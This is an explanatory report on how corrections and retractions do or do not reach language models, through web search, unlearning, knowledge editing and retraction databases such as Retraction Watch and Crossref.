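Those corrections arrived within days, so the models must have looked them up. A published fact-check can therefore change answers quickly, but this doesn't show what a model would say offline. The same applies to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), in which six chatbots with web access debunked about three quarters of the false narratives put to them in July 2026.

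Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on the same ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems that the tools use for each language.

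Not all tests show that models now know which claims are false. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 for models that relied on their built-in knowledge. These models had to choose the right rating from a set of truthfulness labels, which is harder than rejecting a fabrication. A model could recognise that a claim is misleading and still lose points for choosing the wrong label.

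Retracted papers usually receive a formal correction that few people hear about. GPT-4o mini's answers still treated the forged cheetah fossil as real 12 years after the journal retracted the paper, but cast doubt on several widely disputed claims about Covid-19. Publicity for a correction therefore probably matters more than its formal status, although this evidence comes from comparing different kinds of claims. Fact-checkers could test this directly by listing equally prominent falsehoods, choosing at random which ones to debunk first, and later asking models about all of them with web access turned off.

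## Does searching the web at answer time deliver the correction?

A model that searches the web can find a retraction notice when someone asks, even if it never learned about the retraction in training. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to tell retracted studies from valid ones "unless they are allowed to, and do, check online". Search makes answers much more current, but a correction on the publisher's page can still fail to reach the answer. A search can also fetch an old copy that overrides something the model had learned correctly.

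### Where a correction gets lost

If a patient asks a chatbot with web search whether velorin, the invented supplement, shortens migraines, the correction can fail to reach them for any of five reasons.

1. The model doesn't search. If the software leaves that decision to the model, a model that has learned that velorin works may answer straight away. In tests for *Look It Up* (2025), four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it, according to Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*.
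2. The search index is out of date. Search tools look through stored copies of web pages or papers. If a tool stored the velorin paper before the retraction, it returns the unmarked version.
3. The notice is on another page. Many publishers, including *Nature* and the *BMJ*, publish retraction notices as separate articles, as MIT Technology Review points out. A search can return the paper without the notice.
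4. The extracted passage leaves out the banner. Software often gives the model short passages instead of whole pages. If it cuts a 4,000-word article into 200-word passages, the banner is in only one of about 20, and probably not in the one that reports the effect on migraines.
5. The notice reaches the model but doesn't change the answer.

No published test seems to follow a set of retracted papers through all five steps. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, mostly using facts that went out of date.

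### Answers from search snippets

Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or the text of a drug label. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With its own web search, it answered 93.5% correctly, excluding replies that gave no answer.

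In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, Luna opened no page and answered from snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each result. In one test, the team gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and replied yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

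The team then gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same ten search results for each question, always including a page with the current answer. Models gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time when they opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. The models chose when to open a page, so part of the difference could come from differences between the questions.

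A further test on 50 sports claims avoids that problem. Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, and never when the team put that page directly into its input. Qwen3 8B's errors fell only from 16 in 49 to 8 in 49. The team examined this model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and found that in failed cases the page had influenced the model, but not enough to change the answer. The new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers, then fell behind in the final ones.

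For retracted papers, this suggests that where the warning appears matters a great deal. Search results normally show a page's title, so "RETRACTED:" in the title could reach a model that opens none of the results, while a watermark inside the PDF could reach only a model that opens the file.

### Tests of chatbots and research assistants

Three 2025 tests of AI tools on retracted papers are hard to compare, partly because two don't state whether every chatbot had search switched on.

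| Test | Tools | Was search on? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Four research assistants | Yes, all four look up papers or web pages |
| *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* | Six general chatbots and three research assistants | Yes for the research assistants and Perplexity; not stated for the other chatbots |
| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated, though ChatGPT gave links in some answers |

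In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked the four assistants questions based on the 21 retracted medical-imaging papers that Weikuan Gu's team had used. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five. None of the assistants mentioned a retraction.

The makers gave different replies. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, said that its search engine had lacked "great retraction data" until recently. The company had since added data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flagged as retracted and was still gathering other sources. The Allen Institute for AI said ScholarQA did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied that it never claims to be 100% accurate.

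When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the 21 papers. This is the best evidence that a search tool can improve quickly without a new model, but it comes from one small test, and Consensus's answers vary when a question is repeated. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, JMIR), researchers asked each tool every question twice. The second answer changed Consensus's mark on 19 of 75 questions and ChatGPT 4's on two.

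The JMIR study ran from June to September 2025 and tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited papers on Retraction Watch's list, and five had been retracted shortly before the study. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. They counted a paper as handled correctly only if the tool answered all five questions correctly. ChatGPT 5 handled eight papers correctly, and the other general chatbots handled between four and seven. The research assistants (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) handled none correctly. The study suggests that they may rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed.

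Replies that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" were strictly marked as wrong. But the marking was generous on the two topic questions, which a tool passed if it didn't mention the retracted paper. A tool that failed to find the paper therefore got the same mark as one that had filtered it out.

Some of the papers are also poor examples of falsehoods. One reports a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 and republished a corrected version with a similar conclusion. An overview that reports that finding without a warning omits the retraction but doesn't necessarily mislead the reader about the diet.

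Yao and colleagues' results have a similar complication, because they asked three chatbots for the study behind each conclusion, which made the retracted paper the right answer. Together the chatbots named 84 of the 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT named 74, Grok 69 and DeepSeek one. The failure was to name a paper without a warning, which ChatGPT did in about 28 answers and Grok in 37. DeepSeek usually made up a reference instead.

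### A score for citing retracted work

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score that separates the use of retracted papers from their use without a warning. It is

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

Suppose a chatbot's answer about migraine treatments cites 12 papers, 10 of which support a claim. Three of those 10 are retracted, and the answer includes a warning about only one of them. The other two lower the score, so R = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1.

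The score can be high even when an answer relies on retracted papers. If the chatbot added ten more sound papers in support of its claims, R would rise to 0.9, although the answer would still rely on the same two retracted papers. If it repeated the velorin finding without citing anything, R would be 1. Made-up references don't lower the score either. If we count one citation for each of Yao and colleagues' 93 questions, ChatGPT would score about 0.70 and Grok 0.60, while DeepSeek, which invented nearly all its references, would score 0.99.

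Chauhan also notes that a system citing broadly from the scientific literature might score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retracted papers are rare. The score is therefore more useful for contested subjects, where retractions are concentrated. It would need a separate check that the cited papers exist, and it would miss an answer that cites a review based on retracted trials, since the review itself may not have been retracted.

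### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

If a search misses the correction, the user is no worse off than if the model had answered without searching. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a more harmful case, where the model knows the current answer but an old document changes its answer. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

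The team first asked each model the questions without documents and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then added a short statement of the old position, derived from a dated official source, and asked again. In the mildest version, the statement was labelled only with a year, and the prompt didn't tell the model to trust it. On medical questions, 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's became wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own answer, the shares rose to 66% and 75%.

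These are small models from 2024, but GPT-5.5 did no better in June 2026. On its own, it answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, two of 18 in software and two of 15 in platform policy. The test appears to have used the instruction to follow the document, so the model was partly following instructions.

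With the same instruction, six open-weight models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions when the document was up to date. The models followed whichever document they received, so their answers depended on what the search returned.

A date on the document doesn't solve this. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the stated date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one. The table shows how far the share of old answers fell between the two dates.

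| Model | Dates only | With a sentence on when the advice stopped applying |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 points | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 points | 18 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 points | 94 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 points | 100 points |

The larger models could apply an explicit limit almost every time, but they rarely worked out from the dates alone that the advice had expired. A retraction notice in the retrieved text is closer to an explicit limit, so models may be more likely to take it into account. A manuscript on a university site with no such notice gives the model at most a date.

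Even a model that can identify an old document may still follow it. When asked to label documents as current, superseded or uncertain, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without one.

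Search software could instead try to put newer documents first. Ahmed and colleagues built a rule that ranked documents by relevance, date, and any wording that marked a replacement. When the dates were correct, the rule reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, though more than half of the answers were still overturned. Without dates it made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document. Wrong dates are common on the open web. Thompson found that many servers report the time of the crawl as the time a page last changed, so a ten-year-old copy could rank as the newest.

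### Recognising a change and applying all of it

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can update medical recommendations when given the right evidence. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. For each change, the model received the old recommendation, its year and a passage from the newer guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation.

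GPT-5 marked each answer against the new recommendation on three yes-or-no questions. An answer counted as recognising the revision if it reflected the main direction or meaning of the change. It counted as clinically correct if it was consistent with the current guidance, and as fully incorporating the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as the patients covered, the dose, the schedule and the strength of the recommendation.

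In an invented example, a new guideline halves a drug's starting dose for people over 65 and adds a blood test after three months. An answer that halves the dose for everyone reflects the revision but is wrong for younger patients. One that halves it for people over 65 but omits the blood test is incomplete, though a marker could judge it consistent with the guideline.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
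|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models. About 22% of its answers were incomplete and 8.4% were clinically incorrect, so at least three in five of the incomplete answers were still correct. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of those, they judged 61 (42%) clinically incorrect, a higher share than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

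Most of the incomplete answers didn't repeat old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3 4B's answers kept outdated content. Instructing the model to put the new evidence first reduced this to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. The model fully incorporated 72.0% of withdrawn recommendations, the closest equivalent to a retraction, compared with 41.1% of replaced ones.

GPT-5 also extracted and checked the guideline changes, so its mistakes could affect both the questions and the marks. When GPT-5.6 Sol marked Qwen3 4B's answers again, the gap between recognition and full incorporation was nearly the same (31.4 points, compared with 32.3).

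### When does search help most?

Search helps most when the model hasn't learned the correction and the search returns a page that states it. Luna's rise from 23.3% to above 90% on recent facts is close to the best case. Search is riskier when the model already knows the correction, because returning an uncorrected copy can make the answer worse.

The results from Ahmed and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. Suppose a model answers a share c of questions correctly without search, and a share x of its searches return only an outdated document. Llama 3.1 8B gave the current answer about 99% of the time with a current document, and kept about 70% of its correct answers with an outdated one. If an outdated document never fixes a wrong answer, accuracy with search is

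0.99(1 − x) + 0.70cx.

This equals c, the accuracy without search, when x = (0.99 − c) / (0.99 − 0.70c).

| Correct without search | Search does harm if outdated results exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 12% |

The exact percentages would differ for other models, and real searches return several documents. But the better a model knows a set of corrections, the fewer outdated results it takes for search to do more harm than good.

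Nobody seems to have measured how often searches for retracted findings return only uncorrected copies. The share could be high for little-known papers, because Hsiao and Schneider found that only about 5% of later citations of retracted biomedical papers acknowledge the retraction. The question's wording may raise the share further. Chauhan argues that a search phrased around a hypothesis tends to match abstracts that support it better than reports that it failed. The question "Does velorin shorten migraines?" closely resembles the retracted abstract, but a notice that withdraws "the above article" may share no words with it. A search for the paper's title with the word "retracted" would be more likely to find the notice, but only someone who already suspects a problem is likely to try it.

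Publicity can make web search help correct a particular false claim that it previously helped spread. Search almost certainly led chatbots to repeat the bixonimania hoax in 2024, but after *Nature* exposed it, the same kind of search could return news reports that the disease didn't exist.

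## Can a false claim be removed from a trained model?

Web search doesn't change a model's parameters, so anyone who runs the model offline still gets what it learned in training. The most thorough remedy would be to delete the stale texts and retrain the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that their largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The leading commercial models probably cost far more. At the record rate of 2023, journals would retract about 2,000 more papers during those 56 days.

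Developers would therefore like to fix the finished model. Unlearning trains it further to remove a piece of knowledge, and knowledge editing changes its answer about a particular fact. Much unlearning research addresses legal demands for erasure or fears about dangerous knowledge, and little deals with errors.

### What counts as removal?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. Under their strict definition, a model has unlearned a set of training documents named by the developer only if it is practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without them. Many methods only make the model refuse a question, lower the probability of certain words or overwrite one answer with another. The "forgotten" material often returns when someone rewords or translates the question, or trains the model a little more.

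The strict definition concerns documents, but a falsehood usually appears in many of them. If a developer names only the retracted velorin paper, perfect unlearning still leaves a model trained on all the health sites. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that, in experiments on deliberately corrupted training data, even retraining without the identified examples failed to restore accuracy unless the researchers had identified nearly all of the corrupted ones. One method did remove the effect of one kind of corruption from a partial list. But every example corrupted that way contained the same trigger, whereas people who repeat a retracted finding use their own words.

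### The forget term and the retain term

Most unlearning methods need two sets of questions with answers: a forget set about the unwanted claim and a retain set about things the model should still know. Training then lowers the quantity

(average of log p(answer | question) over the forget set) + λ × (average of −log p(answer | question) over the retain set).

The forget term falls as the model assigns less probability to the old answers, which is the reverse of ordinary training. The retain term is the ordinary training loss, weighted by λ. Without the retain term, a model could lower the forget term by getting worse at everything.

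A method called gradient difference uses this formula almost directly. Its weakness is that the forget term has no minimum, so training keeps pushing after the old answer has become extremely unlikely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the forget term with

−(2/β) log σ(β log(p₀ / p)),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the old answer, p is the current one, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β controls how sharply the term responds. The table shows both terms for an answer that started at 95%, with β = 0.3.

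| Current probability of the old answer | Forget term, gradient difference | Forget term, NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | 4.62 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 4.01 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 1.51 |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | 0.41 |

Gradient difference rewards a fall in the false claim's probability from 1% to 0.01% as much as a fall from 95% to 1%, though users would hardly notice the first. NPO rewards the first fall much less, because its loss term levels off towards zero.

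### A test on 91 retracted papers

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* introduces SciUnlearn, an August 2026 benchmark that tests these methods on scientific claims. The researchers took papers from the Dolma corpus and used GPT-5 to extract their main claims. One part of the benchmark covers 141 claims from 91 papers retracted after 2024, and the others cover computer science and medicine.

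For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank and two on whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The researchers kept the questions that Olmo 3 7B answered reliably and divided them into two differently worded sets. They then made the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers about the retracted papers, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

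| Model and method | First set | Second set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| Gradient difference on the first set | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Gradient difference on the second set | 54.9% | 44.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Gradient difference on the first set | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO with a retain term, on the first set | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |
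| NPO with a retain term, on the second set | 44.4% | 1.8% | 56.4% |

After Olmo unlearned the first set of questions, its accuracy on that set fell from 88% to 45%, but its accuracy on the second set fell only from 85% to 78%. Both sets cover the same claims, so a model that had lost the claims should do badly on both. Olmo had mostly learned to avoid certain answers to certain questions. Such a model might answer "false" when asked whether velorin shortens migraines, then pick velorin from a list of migraine treatments.

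The computer science results show this most clearly. After gradient difference on the first set, Olmo got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions in that set wrong and none of the 101 in the second. The change may be even shallower than suppressed wording. In the researchers' printed example, the right answer to a claim's first true-or-false question is "True" and the right answer to its second is "False". If they divided the questions between the sets that way, a general shift towards answering "False" could produce much the same result.

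Forgetting did transfer in one direction. When Olmo unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers, accuracy on the first set fell by 33 points. In computer science, the papers that the model forgot in both wordings tended to have fewer citations, which suggests that less-cited claims are easier to remove. The researchers think that frequently cited claims are more widely repeated in the corpus. If so, the retracted findings that spread the most will be the hardest to unlearn.

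NPO lowered Llama's scores on both sets, but it also lowered its MMLU score from 65% to 51% and its accuracy on claims from papers that the retracted ones cite from 84% to 66%. The second-set scores of 13% and 2% are also too low, because a model that had never read the papers should get roughly a third of these questions right by guessing. Llama had either learned to favour wrong answers or stopped answering in the required form.

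SciUnlearn doesn't include a model retrained without the papers, so nobody knows what score true removal would give. Some of its questions are easy to guess from general knowledge. To show that Olmo had learned the material, the researchers compared its average loss on the benchmark's answers (0.24) with its loss on answers from 2025 papers it could not have read (3.88). Part of that gap could exist because they kept only the questions Olmo answered reliably. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate memory from reasoning, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

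Removal is also hard to measure outside this benchmark. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results depend on how researchers define the target, what they retain and how hard they try to recover the lost knowledge.

### Edits that don't spread

Knowledge editing starts from a fact in three parts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) writes an edit as

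(subject, relation, old object) → (subject, relation, new object),

for example (United States, President, Joe Biden) → (United States, President, Donald Trump). Some methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the parameters that seem to hold the fact, without retraining the whole model.

An edited model usually gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, but often reveals the old one when asked other questions. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's reply contains the new answer and not the old one. The editing method MEMIT succeeded 91% of the time when the question stood alone, but only 46% of the time when text containing the old answer came before it. People who ask about a retracted claim often repeat it, which would tend to make the edit less likely to succeed.

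Edited models also struggle with true-or-false questions. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that every method it tested did much worse when the model had to judge whether a statement of the edited fact was true instead of supplying the answer. Davidson and colleagues' updated models similarly still confirmed the old answer.

An edit also needs to change the model's answers on tasks that depend on the edited fact. Slocum and colleagues compared training on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit, a recent editing method. They split each false account into single-sentence facts and edited them into Llama 3.3 70B. The edited model often learned one aspect of the account but failed to apply it in related tasks, such as writing code or estimating a quantity that depended on it. Models trained on the documents were much better at applying the account. If the same holds for corrections,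 a model edited to correct the claim "velorin shortens migraines" might still include the supplement in a treatment plan.

### Damage to other facts

A correction may fail to reach related facts, and it can also make a model wrong about facts it previously had right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this second effect in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), using a network of 432,562 facts checked against the database Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity, such as Paris. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemma 4 31B, on false replacements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then counted how many facts one to five links away the models had gotten right before but now got wrong.

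Across roughly 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and another fact, about 36% of the previously correct answers became wrong after the update. In one test on Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 94% for facts one link apart and 75% for facts five links apart. Facts whose answer was a well-connected entity were more likely to be lost, and updating such a fact generally made more of the other answers wrong. Similar names explained little of this. A correction about migraines could therefore be riskier than one about a disease that appears in few other facts.

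But the damage may not depend on links between facts. In another test, the team made 100 updates at once and checked facts that shared no entity with any of them. Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90% of its correct answers on these facts too. Gemma lost 77% on one benchmark and only 9% on another. This looks more like general harm from the training, which varies greatly with the model and the data. The updates also replaced true facts with false ones. A real correction does the opposite, so it might conflict less with the rest of what the model has learned.

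Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the model whenever its answers to a few questions about popular facts moved away from the original model's. In the Qwen3.5-9B test, this lowered the average share of tested facts that broke from 80% to 68%. Using random facts instead lowered it to 75%. Even at 68%, the method would be unusable for routine corrections.

### Updating by further training

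Developers can also continue training on new documents without targeting an old claim. *ScienceMeter* (2025) tested five ways of updating models with recent papers, some by training on them and others by putting them in the model's input. The best scores, averaged over two models and two tasks, were 85.9% for preserving existing claims and 71.7% for learning new ones. No method did well on all three of the study's goals, the third being to anticipate later findings. The tests used only computer science abstracts, and the new papers didn't have to contradict the old ones.

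Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, report much better results on facts that change with time. For each of 8,819 changes, they wrote sentences giving both the old and the new fact and when each was true, reworded each sentence ten times and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting text. The model then answered 88.5% of questions about either period correctly.

A second training stage was meant to help the model retrieve what it had stored. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Here the preferred answer came from the source text and the rejected one from the model itself. But 85.2% of the model's own answers were factually correct and differed only in style, so ordinary DPO suppressed correct knowledge, and the overall score fell to 73.8%.

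Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the preference for those pairs and gave each a weight of 0.148/0.852, or about 0.17. Of every 1,000 pairs, 148 then push the model's style one way, and the other 852, with a total weight of 148, push it the other way. The effects on style cancel, but the difference in facts remains. The score rose to 98.2%, while the average score on six general tests fell by only about one percentage point.

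Edited models do far worse at keeping the old fact. In an earlier test, a different model edited with ROME correctly answered 91% of questions about the new fact and 2% of those about the old one. The comparison is rough because the protocols differed, and Yamamoto and Kawahara had trained their model on questions about both periods. They also ran the experiment only once and had GPT-5 mini mark the answers. Still, their result shows that a small model can learn two competing answers without confusing them when its training texts consistently state when each one applies.

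### Should a model forget a retracted claim?

The Yamamoto and Kawahara result suggests an alternative to removing a false claim from a model. A useful model should retain both what a retracted paper claimed and the fact that the journal withdrew it. A patient who has read about velorin needs to learn that the trial was retracted, and a model that retains no information about the trial can't provide that correction. It would also have less information to counter a copy of the paper that a web search might return without a retraction notice.

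| Aim | What the model should reply about velorin | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | That it knows of no evidence | Whether its answers match those of a model trained without any text that repeats the claim, including after rewording and further training |
| Replace | That a reanalysis found no effect | Whether it gives the new answer, rejects the old one, applies the change in related tasks and keeps unrelated facts |
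| Annotate | That a 2019 trial reported a benefit, but the journal retracted it | Whether it mentions the retraction when the user doesn't, can still describe the claim, and raises no false alarms about sound papers |

Making a model forget a claim suits cases where nobody needs to recognise the claim, such as a private detail, but is poorly suited to a famous retracted study. Replacing the claim requires a better answer, which many retractions don't provide. For example, training a model to answer "False" to SciUnlearn's true-or-false questions replaces an unsupported claim with an unsupported denial.

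Unlearning a false claim before training on the correction may not help much either. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested models that handle both text and images on rumours and their corrections. After training on the corrected facts, versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that had first unlearned the rumours scored between 0.895 and 0.914 on written answers about those facts, while a version that had skipped unlearning scored 0.911. The extra step isn't always wasted, though, because one of the five unlearning methods left the rumours clearly weaker, with a score of 0.336 compared with 0.576.

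Annotating matches what journals do, but the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents mostly failed to stop models from learning the claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) gives some reason for hope. In this experiment, each training document about a false fact came after a tag that stated the fact, and the training loss excluded the tag. At all three learning rates tested (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters), the model came to accept a fact when the tag was present. Without the tag, the model's belief stayed at its untrained level at the lowest rate, but at the two higher rates the false fact also appeared in ordinary answers.

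A model can therefore tie a claim to its context, at least under careful training. Making a retraction label work is harder, because the model should recall the label even when a user asks about the claim without mentioning the retraction. Nobody seems to have tested this on real retracted papers.

Developers could instead store facts outside the parameters. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up factual details in a database. The training loss excludes those details, so training does little to make the model memorise them, and a developer can change an entry without retraining the model. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the design from Wikipedia-style facts to general web text. A database entry could hold a claim together with its retraction, although someone would still have to find every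 entry that repeats the claim.

For existing models, software can check answers before users see them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a system that compares a draft answer with a list of things the model should not reveal and rewrites the draft if it finds a match. A similar system could use a list of retracted claims and add a warning to the answer instead of hiding the claim. The developer could update the list daily, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model could run it without the check.

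## Can a data pipeline carry corrections to the next model?

Developers can correct the training data before they train each new model. This requires a list of corrections and a way to find the affected texts among billions of documents.

### The lists that exist

Crossref, which registers DOIs for academic publishers, bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 for $175,000 plus $120,000 a year, according to Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) put the total at over 63,000 retractions in February, and by November Retraction Watch had more than 68,000. Anyone can download the database as a table. Curators update it every working day from journal websites, scholarly databases and readers' reports, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page. Each row gives the paper's title, dates and reasons for retraction, plus its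 DOI and PubMed number if it has them. The table also includes corrections and expressions of concern, but covers them less fully.

Crossref separately collects the retractions that publishers report to it. In 2023 it had about 14,000 of these, compared with Retraction Watch's 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). By August 2026, Tesseract Academy counted 78,907 retracted DOIs in Crossref's records and 60,247 in the Retraction Watch database. Both sources listed 72% of the 80,705 DOIs that appeared in at least one of them. Some of that overlap may come from shared data, because Crossref's search interface now returns Retraction Watch's entries alongside the publishers' own.

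PubMed covers only biomedicine. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs it, labels the retracted paper and the retraction notice differently and links the two. In 2023 PubMed had over 13,000 retracted records, compared with over 36,000 in Retraction Watch, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*. PubMed also misses a few notices for papers it covers. *A systematic review of ENT retractions* found that 4% of 158 PubMed entries for ear, nose and throat papers lacked the publisher's retraction notice.

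Daily updates don't guarantee that a retraction appears quickly. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a thread on Zotero's forum, a user describes a paper that its publisher marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero, which relies on the Retraction Watch database, still hadn't flagged the paper in late March 2026.

Combining several lists catches more papers, but a developer has to check what each flag means. OpenAlex flags 94.5% of retraction notices as if they were retracted papers, according to Tesseract Academy. One of them is *Nature*'s 2023 notice withdrawing a claim of superconductivity near room temperature. A developer who deleted everything OpenAlex flags would delete the corrections too. Crossref makes this mistake with under 1% of notices, but in about a quarter of its retraction records, the notice has the same DOI as the paper, so a program can't tell them apart by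 DOI alone. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, which compared 11 databases, found low agreement even among papers that the databases covered.

A pipeline could also look for a mark in the document itself. NISO's recommended practice, approved in June 2024, lists 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper, eight of them essential, and asks publishers to notify the databases that received the original. It specifies "RETRACTED:" with a colon so that programs don't confuse a withdrawn paper with one titled "Retracted Teeth", for example. The practice doesn't cover ordinary corrections. Among the 225 retracted ear, nose and throat papers, all from before NISO's practice, only 44% had both a linked notice and a watermark. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that more than 20% of the full texts on publishers' own sites weren't marked.

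Outside science, correction signals are harder to use. Many fact-checkers' pages include ClaimReview markup, a block of code that gives the claim, who made it and the verdict. It can also link to pages where the claim appeared, which would help a developer find them. But text extraction normally discards this code, and the links are unlikely to cover every page that repeats the claim.

Wikipedia's record of changes is nearly complete and immediately available, but nothing in it reliably distinguishes factual corrections from changes in wording. Shi and colleagues used a Crossref service that logs DOI links on Wikipedia to find articles citing retracted papers, then had to check by hand whether editors had corrected those articles.

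News stories have no identifier, like a DOI, that links a story to its correction and to copies on other sites. Outlets usually post corrections on the story's own page. To detect silent edits, someone has to save each story repeatedly and compare the versions, as the NewsDiffs project began doing in 2012 for a few large outlets.

### A procedure to repeat at each release

Researchers have already carried out most of the steps a developer would need, though usually for other purposes. For example, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* used the Retraction Watch database to find retracted papers in the Dolma corpus.

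1. **Select the corrections.** The developer downloads the latest lists and sets aside notices, reinstated papers and retractions caused by a publisher's mistake. This can shrink a list considerably. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, started with 55,237 Retraction Watch records and kept 39,468 after dropping such cases, republished papers and papers missing from the Scopus index.
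2. **Match by identifier, then by title.** The program compares DOIs and PubMed numbers with those in the corpus. If a document has neither, it compares titles, as Memon and colleagues did. Gracia matched long, unique titles and publication years, and 145 of 150 checked matches were right. About 3% of matches led to another publication of the same work, which a developer would often want to find anyway.
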